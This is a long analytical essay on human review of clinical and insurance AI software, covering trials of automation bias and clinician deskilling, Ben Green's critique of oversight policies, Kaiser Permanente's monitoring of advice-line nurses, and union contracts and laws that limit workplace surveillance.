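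In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model at a Michigan hospital system and found that only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 88 percent of the time, but would have dismissed the alerts for all the septic patients the software found. The model also gave no alert for 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. A right to override doesn't help these patients, because the nurse has no alert to override. She has to notice the illness herself, which is harder if she has come to rely on the software.

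### What changes the result

One common proposal is to make clinicians decide before they see the software's output. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

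This does not show that deciding first is useless. GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so being swayed by it usually helped. Deciding first may make a doctor more likely to resist both bad and good advice, which would raise *c* and *w*. Its value would then depend on how reliable the software is.

In the trial, GPT-4 also apparently repeated diagnoses the doctor had typed, although its list was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3 percent of the time when the AI had. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should record the clinician's answer without showing it to the software.

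Explanations can help clinicians or mislead them, depending on their format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no help, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help. Those who saw the list followed its top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with about 30 percent for those who saw the reasoning.

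Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps radiologists find its errors. Their figures support this when the comparison is with a list of five diagnoses, but hardly at all when it is with a single diagnosis without reasoning, because radiologists who saw only the single diagnosis followed wrong advice in 25 to 31 percent of cases. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it had to set out its steps.

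Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the skin disease study, physicians who began with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but the result fits an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which visual explanations failed to undo the harm from biased recommendations. Showing a clinician the basis for a recommendation, as American device law encourages, can therefore also lead her to think she doesn't need to check it.

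Warnings about uncertainty look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, together with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the improvement came from the additional software. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light could make a doctor less likely to catch it.

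Training has not solved the problem, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had just completed 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. Clinical experience seems to offer more protection, but less experienced clinicians, who gain most from the software, may be the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

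Workload probably makes all of this worse. Doctors in the trials of written cases typically had nine to thirteen minutes per case, while reviewers at some insurers have reportedly had seconds. People defer to software more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and a shortage of time makes any output hard to verify. Hurried reviewers are therefore likely to correct a smaller share of errors than participants in these experiments did.

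The frequency of errors also affects whether clinicians catch them. In the experiments, the advice was wrong in between an eighth and half of cases. A reviewer whose software errs once in 200 cases may go days without finding a mistake and stop looking closely. If *c* falls as the software improves, review is even harder to justify on accuracy alone than the table above suggests.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

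A clinician can catch the software's errors only if she can still do the task herself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

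If reviewers' ability to correct errors also fell by about a fifth, a *c* of 0.40 would become about 0.32. With software that is 90 percent accurate, review would then do more harm than good if the reviewer wrongly overrode more than 3.6 percent of correct outputs.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men, although the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In a published reply to critics, the researchers called their work hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that if using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits.

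van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in one of the critical letters that the doctors may have reallocated their skills. A doctor who expects software to spot polyps can spend more attention on exposing every part of the bowel. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails or misleads, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. They would also have hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately.

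In a larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before they had it. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 percent before and 27.2 percent after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it.

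The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also ignored small polyps. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to review, because clinicians who check software's output keep using it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that people often expect a human to oversee AI's decisions, which is a problem if AI leads the human experts to put in less effort.

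### When software alone does better

Several studies have compared clinicians who use software with the software alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

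| Study | Clinicians without the AI | Clinicians with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74 percent | 76 percent | 92 percent |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75 percent | 82 to 85 percent | 87 percent |
| Chanda and colleagues (correct answers) | 70.8 percent | 82.6 percent | 87.5 percent |

The gap in the second row could be due to chance. The doctors in that row used a version of GPT-4 designed to compare their reasoning with its own, which may be why they gained much more than the doctors in the first row. GPT-4 also outperformed every group of radiologists in the study of explanations. The radiologists who saw its reasoning disagreed with about 70 percent of its wrong diagnoses, but their overall accuracy implies that they reached the right diagnosis in at most about 37 percent of those cases.

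A law requiring a doctor to approve every output would reduce accuracy on tests like these. GPT-4 is an old model, and a more accurate one would make even fewer errors for reviewers to correct. But somebody had already examined the patients in these written cases and chosen which facts to include. A nurse at the bedside can see things the software may have no record of, such as a loose sensor or a patient struggling to finish a sentence.

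This difference makes the case for review stronger at the bedside than at an insurer, where the doctor usually sees only the file. An insurer's reviewer can still help by reading notes that the software missed or by calling the treating clinician, and some laws encourage both. The results for GPT-4 also don't show how accurate insurers' software is. UnitedHealth, for example, has not had to disclose the data behind nH Predict.

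Reviewing selected cases may be better than reviewing all of them or none. Suppose the software is right in 95 percent of 800 ordinary cases and 70 percent of 200 unusual ones, which makes it 90 percent accurate overall. A reviewer corrects 40 percent of the errors she checks but wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct answers. If she checks every case, accuracy falls to 89.5 percent. If she checks only the unusual cases, it rises to 91.7 percent. However, unusual cases are hard to identify. If the software selects them, the reviewer never sees the errors it makes with high confidence.

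Selective review conflicts with laws that require a clinician to approve every denial, and with the view of Britain's data protection regulator that spot checks are not enough. These positions make more sense if wrongful denials are much worse than wrongful approvals, or if review has purposes other than accuracy.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues more broadly that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that policies call for. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human involvement. He objects to all three approaches. American judges, for example, often override software recommendations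 to release defendants before trial, and some treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In the terms of the model, these judges have a high *w*, and their mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad software acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about errors by saying that staff make the final decision. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. He had also said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, even an investigator who caught 90 percent of the errors would let through almost ten false matches in every hundred results.

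The same thing could happen with insurance denials if the doctor who signs the letter takes the blame for inaccurate software. None of the denial laws described earlier requires an insurer to find out how many of the software's errors its doctors catch.

Green would restrict agencies' use of algorithms rather than leave the decisions to software. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the task and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If the software was too unreliable to use without constant overrides, the agency would have to improve or abandon it.

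Defenders of human oversight mostly respond by setting out the conditions under which it could work. Sterz and colleagues find many of their own conditions in Europe's AI Act. On this view, failures like Australia's Robodebt scheme happen when institutions deny reviewers what they need. This is a fair answer to the claim that oversight can never work, but it doesn't address Green's complaint that governments adopt software without checking whether those conditions are met.

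*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must approve every decision from one who monitors a system and can step in. Someone who is really able to monitor the system may protect people better than someone who approves each case perfunctorily. For example, a hospital could have a small team track a triage tool's errors and suspend the tool when errors rise, instead of relying on a tired nurse to catch them one at a time. This would help future patients more than the patient currently being triaged.

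Testing whether oversight works is harder than requiring it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes how auditors could turn the AI Act's requirements into a checklist, asking whether the overseer is trained and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could pass such an audit while its reviewers missed nearly every error. It could test oversight more directly by mixing cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work, then counting how many of the software's errors she corrected and how many of its correct outputs she changed. The organisation would need to keep those cases from affecting real patients, and to use the results to judge the system before blaming the reviewer.

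Green's first claim now looks somewhat too strong, because reviewers catch some errors and the trial with traffic lights suggests that better design can help them catch more. His second claim still holds, because it requires only that institutions rely on review without knowing how well it works.

### Purposes other than accuracy

A patient may want a person to decide even if software would be right slightly more often. Someone should be accountable if the decision is careless, explain it in terms she can understand, and listen if she disputes it. A signature on a denial may not serve any of these separate purposes.

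Responsibility is the issue most closely tied to accuracy. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for a wrong denial only if she had a reasonable chance of noticing the error. If her employer gives her only seconds to decide, the employer is mainly responsible, even if she signed the denial letter.

A reviewer's usefulness in explaining decisions depends less on whether she catches errors. California requires insurers to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision, which would be useful even if that professional nearly always agreed with the software. But the professional has to know the actual reasons for the decision. If she simply accepted the software's recommendation, she will probably have made up any explanation she gives afterward.

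People can contest a decision even if no one reviewed it beforehand. If the stroke patient completes two full therapy sessions after the refusal, she needs someone who will consider the new evidence and can reverse the decision before she loses her place in rehabilitation.

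## How monitoring changes clinicians' decisions

Suppose a stroke patient's nurse spent eleven minutes on an alert because she was looking for a loose sensor. The ward manager's dashboard shows that she was slower than average but not why, which gives the nurse a reason to handle the next alert differently.

### From a record to the next decision

The hospital's system records data on a clinician's work, such as how long she takes to respond to an alert. Software combines these data into a score, which the hospital compares with a target. If she misses the target, a manager raises it with her. When the next alert appears, she anticipates another such conversation and may accept the recommendation without going to the bedside.

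A clinician may expect to be questioned about her times even if no manager has ever spoken to her, because she has watched a colleague explain hers. Her employer could still truthfully say that it has never disciplined anyone for an override. STAT reported targets at naviHealth, where managers allegedly compared patients' stays with the software's predictions. Those targets would put pressure on care coordinators in the same way.

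Employers can start this process with several kinds of trace, and each leaves out something a manager would need to know.

| Trace | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Record-system logs | Who opened a file, when, and what they entered | Whether they thought about what they read |
| Location badges | Where a nurse was and for how long | What she did there |
| Call length | How long a caller occupied a nurse | Why the call was long, or whether the advice was right |
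| Automated tone ratings | Words used and features of the voice | Whether the patient felt cared for |
| Override rates | How often a clinician rejects the software's output | Which of them was right |
| Productivity scores | How a clinician compares with others on the chosen measures | Harder patients, and work that nobody measures |

Override rates are especially easy to misread. In Nanji and colleagues' study of medication alerts, clinicians were usually right to override allergy alerts and usually wrong to override kidney alerts, so two doctors who each override half their alerts could be practising very differently.

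Staff may object to a record of their actions because of what managers could do with it later. In 2001 a London hospital gave nurses badges with a distress button because people were attacking or abusing them almost daily. The hospital also decided to link the badges to the nurse-call system, so managers could see where each nurse was and how long she took to respond. The nurses refused to wear the badges, even though this meant giving up the distress button, and the hospital never used the system, according to *Real-time locating systems (RTLS) in healthcare*, whose second author worked on the project. In *Factors That Influence Successful Adoption of Real-Time Location Systems*, a study of dementia care, staff also feared that tracking would extend to their breaks and productivity. Managers made it clear that they would monitor only patients, which helped staff accept the system.

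### Kaiser Permanente's advice line

Kaiser patients who phone for advice may speak to a nurse, who asks about their symptoms and decides how soon they need care. Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Report 2018* (2019) counts 915 nurses in these call centres and 3.5 million patient calls. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses describe how the company monitors this work.

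Reportedly, nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting, and call time counts towards a monthly score. Software also tries to predict each day whether a nurse is being unproductive or answering calls too slowly. Nurses must follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. When the lines are busy, they typically get 30 seconds or less between calls. They used to have about ten minutes to finish their notes or recover from a hard conversation.

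In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients. Nurses petitioned against it and the test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. One nurse said the AI graded them wrong "all the time". National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine January-February 2018* (2018) describes an earlier Kaiser scoring key that did not count "good luck" as an expression of empathy, and did not count "take care" if it was the only such expression.

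Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour, until the police arrived. She expected the call to spoil her average for weeks and lead to questions from managers. Another nurse, who spoke anonymously, took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse first thought the woman was suicidal, then realised she was in shock and needed somebody to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back for fear of a lower score and a reprimand.

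The second call is the clearer example of lost discretion. In the first, Sanchez stayed on the line, and a nurse can easily defend a long call with someone who is suicidal. Time spent comforting a woman in shock is harder to justify to a manager, and no measure would have recorded that the nurse failed to comfort her.

How much a long call affects a nurse's score depends on how Kaiser calculates it. Suppose she takes 300 calls a month, roughly what the 2018 figures imply, and they average 12 minutes. A 65-minute call would raise her monthly average by only 11 seconds, but on a day with 15 calls it would raise her daily average by three and a half minutes. If managers instead flag every call over 15 minutes, a 16-minute call counts the same as a 65-minute one, and her incentive to hang up is strongest just before the limit. Sanchez's fear about her average therefore seems exaggerated if only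 the monthly figure matters, but a nurse who doesn't know the formula has reason to guard against all three measures.

Pa Vue, who has also represented nurses in performance meetings, says she has seen them get lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's recommendation. She recalls losing points herself for repeating advice to a patient with unusual symptoms and possible heart trouble. If she is right, Kaiser's nurses can override the software, but doing so can lower their scores.

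Kaiser denies that it uses average handle time, the mean length of a worker's calls, to assess performance. This could be true alongside much of what the nurses describe, because a manager can criticise individual long calls without calculating an average. But Kaiser also says that it does not "enforce call time metrics", which directly contradicts the nurses. The company told The Markup that its tools support quality assurance under human review, but declined to answer questions about the tone tool or its use of AI to evaluate nurses. *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (Twenter, 2026) reported that the dispute was still going on during contract talks in September. Kaiser could settle much of it by publishing the formula for the monthly score.

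The public evidence about current practice therefore consists of seven nurses' accounts and a company statement. At least three of the nurses have represented colleagues for the union, which was about to negotiate with Kaiser. Representatives mostly see the cases that go badly, but they have also sat in the meetings. Sanchez says that managers found colleagues had done everything right except keep the call under 15 minutes, though she has not seen anyone dismissed for it. The union's 2018 magazine also describes a warning memo that compared a nurse's average handle time and calls per hour unfavourably with regional averages. If that account is accurate, Kaiser used the measure then, but this doesn't prove it still does.

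Nobody has shown that time pressure on these calls harmed patients. A request for state records in 2024 found no complaints against Kaiser about call times. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because a patient may never learn what the nurse left out, and the nurse loses contact when the call ends. There is some reason to expect clinical harm as well as distress, since studies cited in *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* link better communication to more accurate decisions, and callers satisfied with the conversation are more likely to follow the advice.

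### Why employers measure time

A long call also keeps other patients waiting. Ten nurses who each spend six hours a day on the phone can take 300 calls at 12 minutes each, but only 240 at 15 minutes, and one of the 60 callers still waiting may be having a heart attack. Managers therefore need to know how long calls take, but they can plan staffing from the department's average without knowing each nurse's average.

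The argument for individual figures is that some nurses waste time. Hegarty and Massaro (2026), in *Clinical Newsletter for Telehealth Triage Nurses*, describe a review of 21 calls at Children's Hospital Colorado that ran over 15 minutes, against a benchmark of 10. Seven were long because of disorganised questioning, slow documentation or difficulty reaching a decision. The other 14 were long because the caller was anxious, the case was complex, or the caller questioned the nurse's advice to seek urgent care. Two children in the last group were admitted to hospital after their caregivers were initially reluctant to go. Ending those two calls at 15 minutes might have improved a nurse's average but left a sick child at home.

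Hegarty and Massaro still favour timing calls. They recommend a visible timer and a limit of two or three pieces of advice, because anxious callers can't absorb more. The limit that Kaiser's nurses resent therefore has a clinical rationale. But a threshold alone can't show why calls are long, which the Colorado reviewer decided only after listening to the recordings.

Daily figures are even harder to interpret. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, nurses' calls averaged 4 minutes 44 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes 48 seconds. If a nurse's calls varied that much and she took 16 a day, chance alone would put her daily average more than 42 seconds above her long-run average on about one day in six. Typical lengths also differ between services, so a target taken from another service could be badly wrong. Mohammed, Clements and colleagues (2012),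 in *Factors which influence the length of an out-of-hours telephone consultation*, found a mean of 7.8 minutes across 128,717 British consultations.

### When feedback improves care

The best evidence on how measuring clinicians affects their practice comes from audit and feedback, in which someone compares a clinician's practice with a standard and tells her the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a review of 292 randomised trials, found that feedback increased the share of care meeting the standard by an average of 6.2 percentage points, equivalent to a doctor following a guideline for about 66 patients in 100 instead of 60. The median improvement was smaller, at 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no gain. Most of the trials involved doctors, and many combined feedback with training or reminders.

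Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for infections that the drugs can't cure. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, pooled randomised trials and found that feedback reduced antibiotic prescribing, though by very different amounts. In one trial in Boston and Los Angeles, clinicians received a monthly email for 18 months with their rate of inappropriate prescriptions. It also told them whether they were a "top performer" and, if not, what the top performers' rate was. Their prescribing improved. Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback*, then tested whether the emails had lowered job satisfaction. On a five-point scale, it was 0.11 points higher among clinicians who got the emails than among those who did not. The difference could be due to chance, but the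 result rules out a drop of 0.32 points, the size the researchers had defined as important.

Showing doctors how they ranked against their peers did not improve preventive care in a Californian health system, and it lowered their job satisfaction and increased burnout. Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, ran a five-month experiment with 199 primary care physicians and 46,631 patients. They measured the share of recommended preventive care that a doctor's patients had completed in the previous three months. According to UCLA Health, one group of doctors saw only their own rate, while another also saw their rank and a list of the 25 doctors with the highest rates.

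Doctor and colleagues point to several differences between the trials. Physicians control what they prescribe, but they can recommend a colonoscopy and still lose points if the patient doesn't go. The antibiotic emails were private, whereas colleagues could see the Californian list. Any physician could become a top performer on antibiotics by matching the best rate, but the list had room for only 25. If all 199 were eligible, about seven out of eight could not be on it. Because the trials differed in all these ways, comparing them can't establish which difference mattered most.

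### Stress and turnover

Research on monitoring in call centres has similar findings, although the workers are not clinicians. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) surveyed 1,894 unionised workers at American telecommunications companies. Emotional exhaustion was lower among those who said their employer used monitoring to develop their skills, and lower still among those who thought the metrics were reasonable. Whether workers thought the metrics were reasonable accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in exhaustion. Only 5.4 percent of the workers approached took part, and exhausted people may judge the same metrics more harshly, so the survey can't establish that better metrics would reduce exhaustion.

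In related research by Doellgast and O'Brady, call-centre workers under more stress were absent more often and more likely to want to quit. Kaiser's three advice-line call centres in Northern California hired 92 nurses in 2016 and lost 191, according to figures the union obtained from the company. National Nurses United blames the harsh environment, including the monitoring, but the figures don't record why anyone left. High turnover would itself affect patients, because new nurses have less experience to draw on when the software is wrong.

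Doctors report similar effects from patient satisfaction scores. In *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout*, 84 of 107 physicians who treated spine pain said the scores contributed to burnout, and 31 had considered leaving their job or career because of them. The scores affected pay for 23 and performance reviews for 39. A pain specialist may get a poor rating for appropriately refusing to prescribe a risky opioid.

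Monitoring can also improve work. *The Invisible Eye?*, a study that included two call centres, found that employees scored higher on call quality, a fairer target than speed, when assessments were more frequent. Managers may have had other reasons to assess some workers more often, so the frequency itself may not explain the higher scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

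### What turns feedback into coercion

Data on a clinician's own decisions can help or frighten her, depending largely on who sees it. Cochrane found that feedback worked better when it covered the individual rather than her team, and when it involved a respected colleague she knew. Hiding individual results from everyone would therefore waste much of their value. A hospital could show a nurse her own override rate but show her manager only the ward's, so that she could learn from her rate without having to defend it to her manager.

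The effect of monitoring also depends on how employers use the results. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* reports that workers could adopt the suggestions that made sense when AI ratings of their calls were used only for coaching, but when the ratings counted in performance evaluations, the context was often lost and the results became more arbitrary. Once a rating affects discipline or pay, a nurse can't safely ignore it, even when she knows it is wrong. Support from managers may reduce the effect. UCLA Health reports that when leaders explained a comparison and offered help, doctors were more likely to believe that the leaders meant well.

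A score is also unfair if it doesn't account for difficult cases. Kaiser's nurses say that calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. Suppose one nurse averages 11 minutes on ordinary calls and 28 on interpreted calls, while a second averages 12.5 and 32. If 30 percent of the first nurse's calls need an interpreter and only 5 percent of the second's do, the first averages 16.1 minutes overall and the second 13.5. A manager enforcing a 15-minute target would reprimand the first nurse, even though she is faster on both kinds of call.

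The antibiotic trial largely avoided this problem because it counted only infections for which antibiotics are inappropriate. The right decision was the same for nearly every patient measured, so there was little legitimate discretion for the feedback to suppress, although a doctor could still improve her rate by recording a different diagnosis. No such standard exists for how long a call with a dying woman should last. Employers can measure this kind of prescribing fairly cheaply, but they have to listen to the call to judge whether its length was appropriate.

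Clinicians need a way to correct monitoring records. Some American hospitals use badges to detect whether staff clean their hands. *Healthcare staff perceptions of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* reports that 48 percent of staff familiar with one such system thought it failed to record events accurately. One of their concerns was that some dispensers had no sensor. The system would not record a nurse cleaning her hands at one of those dispensers, so she would look careless unless she could add a note and somebody read it.

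*Association of Peer Comparison Emails With Electronic Health Record Documentation* found signs that emails comparing oncologists with their peers encouraged them to record patients' cancer stage. But nobody knows how many such comparisons doctors can receive before the comparisons cause burnout or doctors stop reading them. Cochrane found, contrary to its researchers' expectations, that repeated feedback had smaller effects.

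Some findings warrant coercion. If a drug cabinet's log shows that a nurse removed ten doses of morphine, but patients' charts show only seven given, the hospital must find out what happened to the other three. Privately emailing her a comparison with her peers would not be enough. The same applies to a doctor who bills for visits that, according to appointment records, never took place. In both cases, an investigator can establish what happened without second-guessing anyone's clinical judgment. The hospital must still let the nurse explain before punishing her, because she may have discarded the three doses and forgotten to record it.

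## Contracts and laws that limit the monitoring of clinicians

Suppose a hospital's monitoring dashboard shows that a nurse spent eleven minutes on an alert caused by a loose sensor, and her manager gives her a written warning for it. Her options depend mainly on where she works. In the United States, a hospital can usually discipline a nurse who has no union for any reason that isn't illegal. If she has a union contract, her union can take the case to an arbitrator. In Germany, the hospital might have needed the consent of its employees' representatives before it switched the dashboard on. From July 2027, California will require a person to check disciplinary decisions that rest mainly on software, even at hospitals with no union.

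### From bargaining to arbitration

Private employers in the United States whose workers are unionized must bargain with the union over wages, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this duty, has long applied it to surveillance. In 1997 it held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras in the workplace. Employers would probably also have to bargain over a dashboard that times nurses and whose data can be used to discipline them.

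The duty to bargain does not require either side to agree. If talks over a new contract reach deadlock, the hospital may generally impose its last offer, and the nurses may strike. A hospital can also argue that the union gave up its right to bargain over monitoring by signing a contract that leaves technology to management. The NLRB has changed its position more than once on how explicit such a contract must be. In December 2024, in a case about cameras that an employer had put in its trucks, it returned to requiring a clear and unmistakable waiver.

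Some nurses have no right to bargain collectively because US labor law excludes supervisors from that right. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the professional judgment a nurse uses in directing other staff can help make her a supervisor. A charge nurse with a lot of discretion may therefore have less protection for that discretion than the nurses she directs.

Even when an employer breaks its duty to bargain over monitoring, the resulting discipline may stand. Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining and disciplined workers for misconduct the cameras recorded. The company had broken the law, but in 2007 the NLRB refused to reverse the discipline.

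A clause in the contract gives the nurse a more direct remedy. She or her union representative files a grievance, a written complaint that the hospital has breached the contract. Her manager answers first, then more senior managers. If their answers don't satisfy the union, it can take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the two sides choose. The union, not the nurse, normally decides whether to go that far. The arbitrator can order the hospital to withdraw the warning, and courts rarely overturn a decision based on the contract.

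The clearest recent examples of this process working for nurses concern staffing. *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the hospital no longer has a clause that would have blocked the award. According to the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), nurses at two other New York systems, Montefiore and Mount Sinai, won expedited arbitration of staffing disputes in 2023, with possible financial penalties payable to nurses.

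Disputes over staffing are easier to arbitrate than disputes over software. An arbitrator can tell whether a hospital broke a limit of five patients per nurse by counting the patients. When a contract promises nurses a voice in new technology, the arbitrator must first decide what that promise requires, and then what the hospital owes the nurses for breaking it.

### What different clauses let a nurse do

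An advance-notice clause requires the hospital to tell the union about a system before introducing it. Nurses could then ask what the system will record, and the union could demand talks. Workers seem to want such notice. Hsu reports in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that 94 percent of 1,200 workers surveyed by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. But notice helps little if the hospital has already signed a five-year contract with the vendor.

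Many agreements refer questions about technology to a joint committee of managers and staff. The committee's value depends on what happens when the two sides disagree. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drafted for university staff rather than clinicians, is unusually explicit in entitling the university to use AI "in its sole discretion", and it lets the union raise concerns with a committee for discussion. Under these terms, a nurse could explain to the committee that the dashboard doesn't account for loose sensors, but the hospital would not have to change anything, and an arbitrator would have no breach to remedy. A committee would have more influence if it could send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

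Other clauses preserve professional judgment. If the hospital disciplined a nurse for dismissing an alert, she could argue that she had examined the patient and decided the alert was wrong. The arbitrator would then have to distinguish judgment from neglect. When Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, he doubted that California's Labor Commissioner could do this, and most arbitrators have no medical training either. But the hospital and the union can choose an arbitrator who knows hospitals and can call clinical experts.

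Some trucking contracts ban discipline based only on monitoring data. The Teamsters' national contract with UPS has for years barred the company from firing a driver "solely" on information from GPS, unless the driver was dishonest. Under similar wording, a hospital could not fire a nurse because her location badge showed her in a storeroom for twenty minutes, unless it had other evidence that she was neglecting patients. But a hospital can usually find a second reason, which is a weakness of every "solely" rule. The rule may also add less protection than it appears to, because most union contracts already require just cause for discipline, and arbitrators generally expect an employer to investigate before it punishes anyone.

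With access to her own data, the nurse could show that she spent three of the eleven minutes replacing the sensor. If she has a union, federal labor law usually lets it demand records relevant to a grievance, so this clause is most useful for correcting a record before anyone uses it against her.

Job-protection clauses have the least to do with monitoring. National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, says that its 2025 contract at HCA's Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose, California, has "strong new language protecting RNs from replacement by technology". The union also says that a contract at USC Verdugo Hills Hospital in Glendale, California, includes protections against the expansion of AI in nursing. A nurse could cite such language to challenge a layoff, but it wouldn't stop the hospital from timing her work.

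All of these clauses depend on how the contract defines the technology. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an inventory of tools that nurses encounter, includes systems that learn patterns from data but leaves out older scores that assign points by fixed rules. That definition suits research, but in a contract it would exclude the dashboard that troubles our nurse, which only subtracts one time from another and averages the results. A monitoring clause is safer if it covers the collection of data about staff, whatever kind of program collects it.

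### HCA, New York, Pittsburgh and Kaiser

In October 2024, nurses at 17 hospitals run by HCA, one of the largest American hospital companies, approved new three-year contracts. National Nurses United's *Nurses at 17 HCA facilities in six states ratify new union contracts* (2024) says the contracts give nurses "a say in the implementation of new technology", including AI. The nurses had authorized strikes but did not need to hold one. In *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* (Becker's Hospital Review), HCA says it works closely with doctors and nurses on technology to improve workflows and reduce administrative work. Its statement mentions no limit on what the company may do.

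More than 15,000 nurses at three New York hospital systems went on strike in January 2026, and the last of them returned after 41 days, according to AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that about 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, settled on February 11, and that the union listed protections on AI among their gains. Mount Sinai was already using AI to track how long nurses take to give certain drugs, according to a union account in National Nurses United's magazine. The hospital may have a good reason, such as detecting opioid theft. The union's list of gains does not show whether the new contract restricts how managers use those times.

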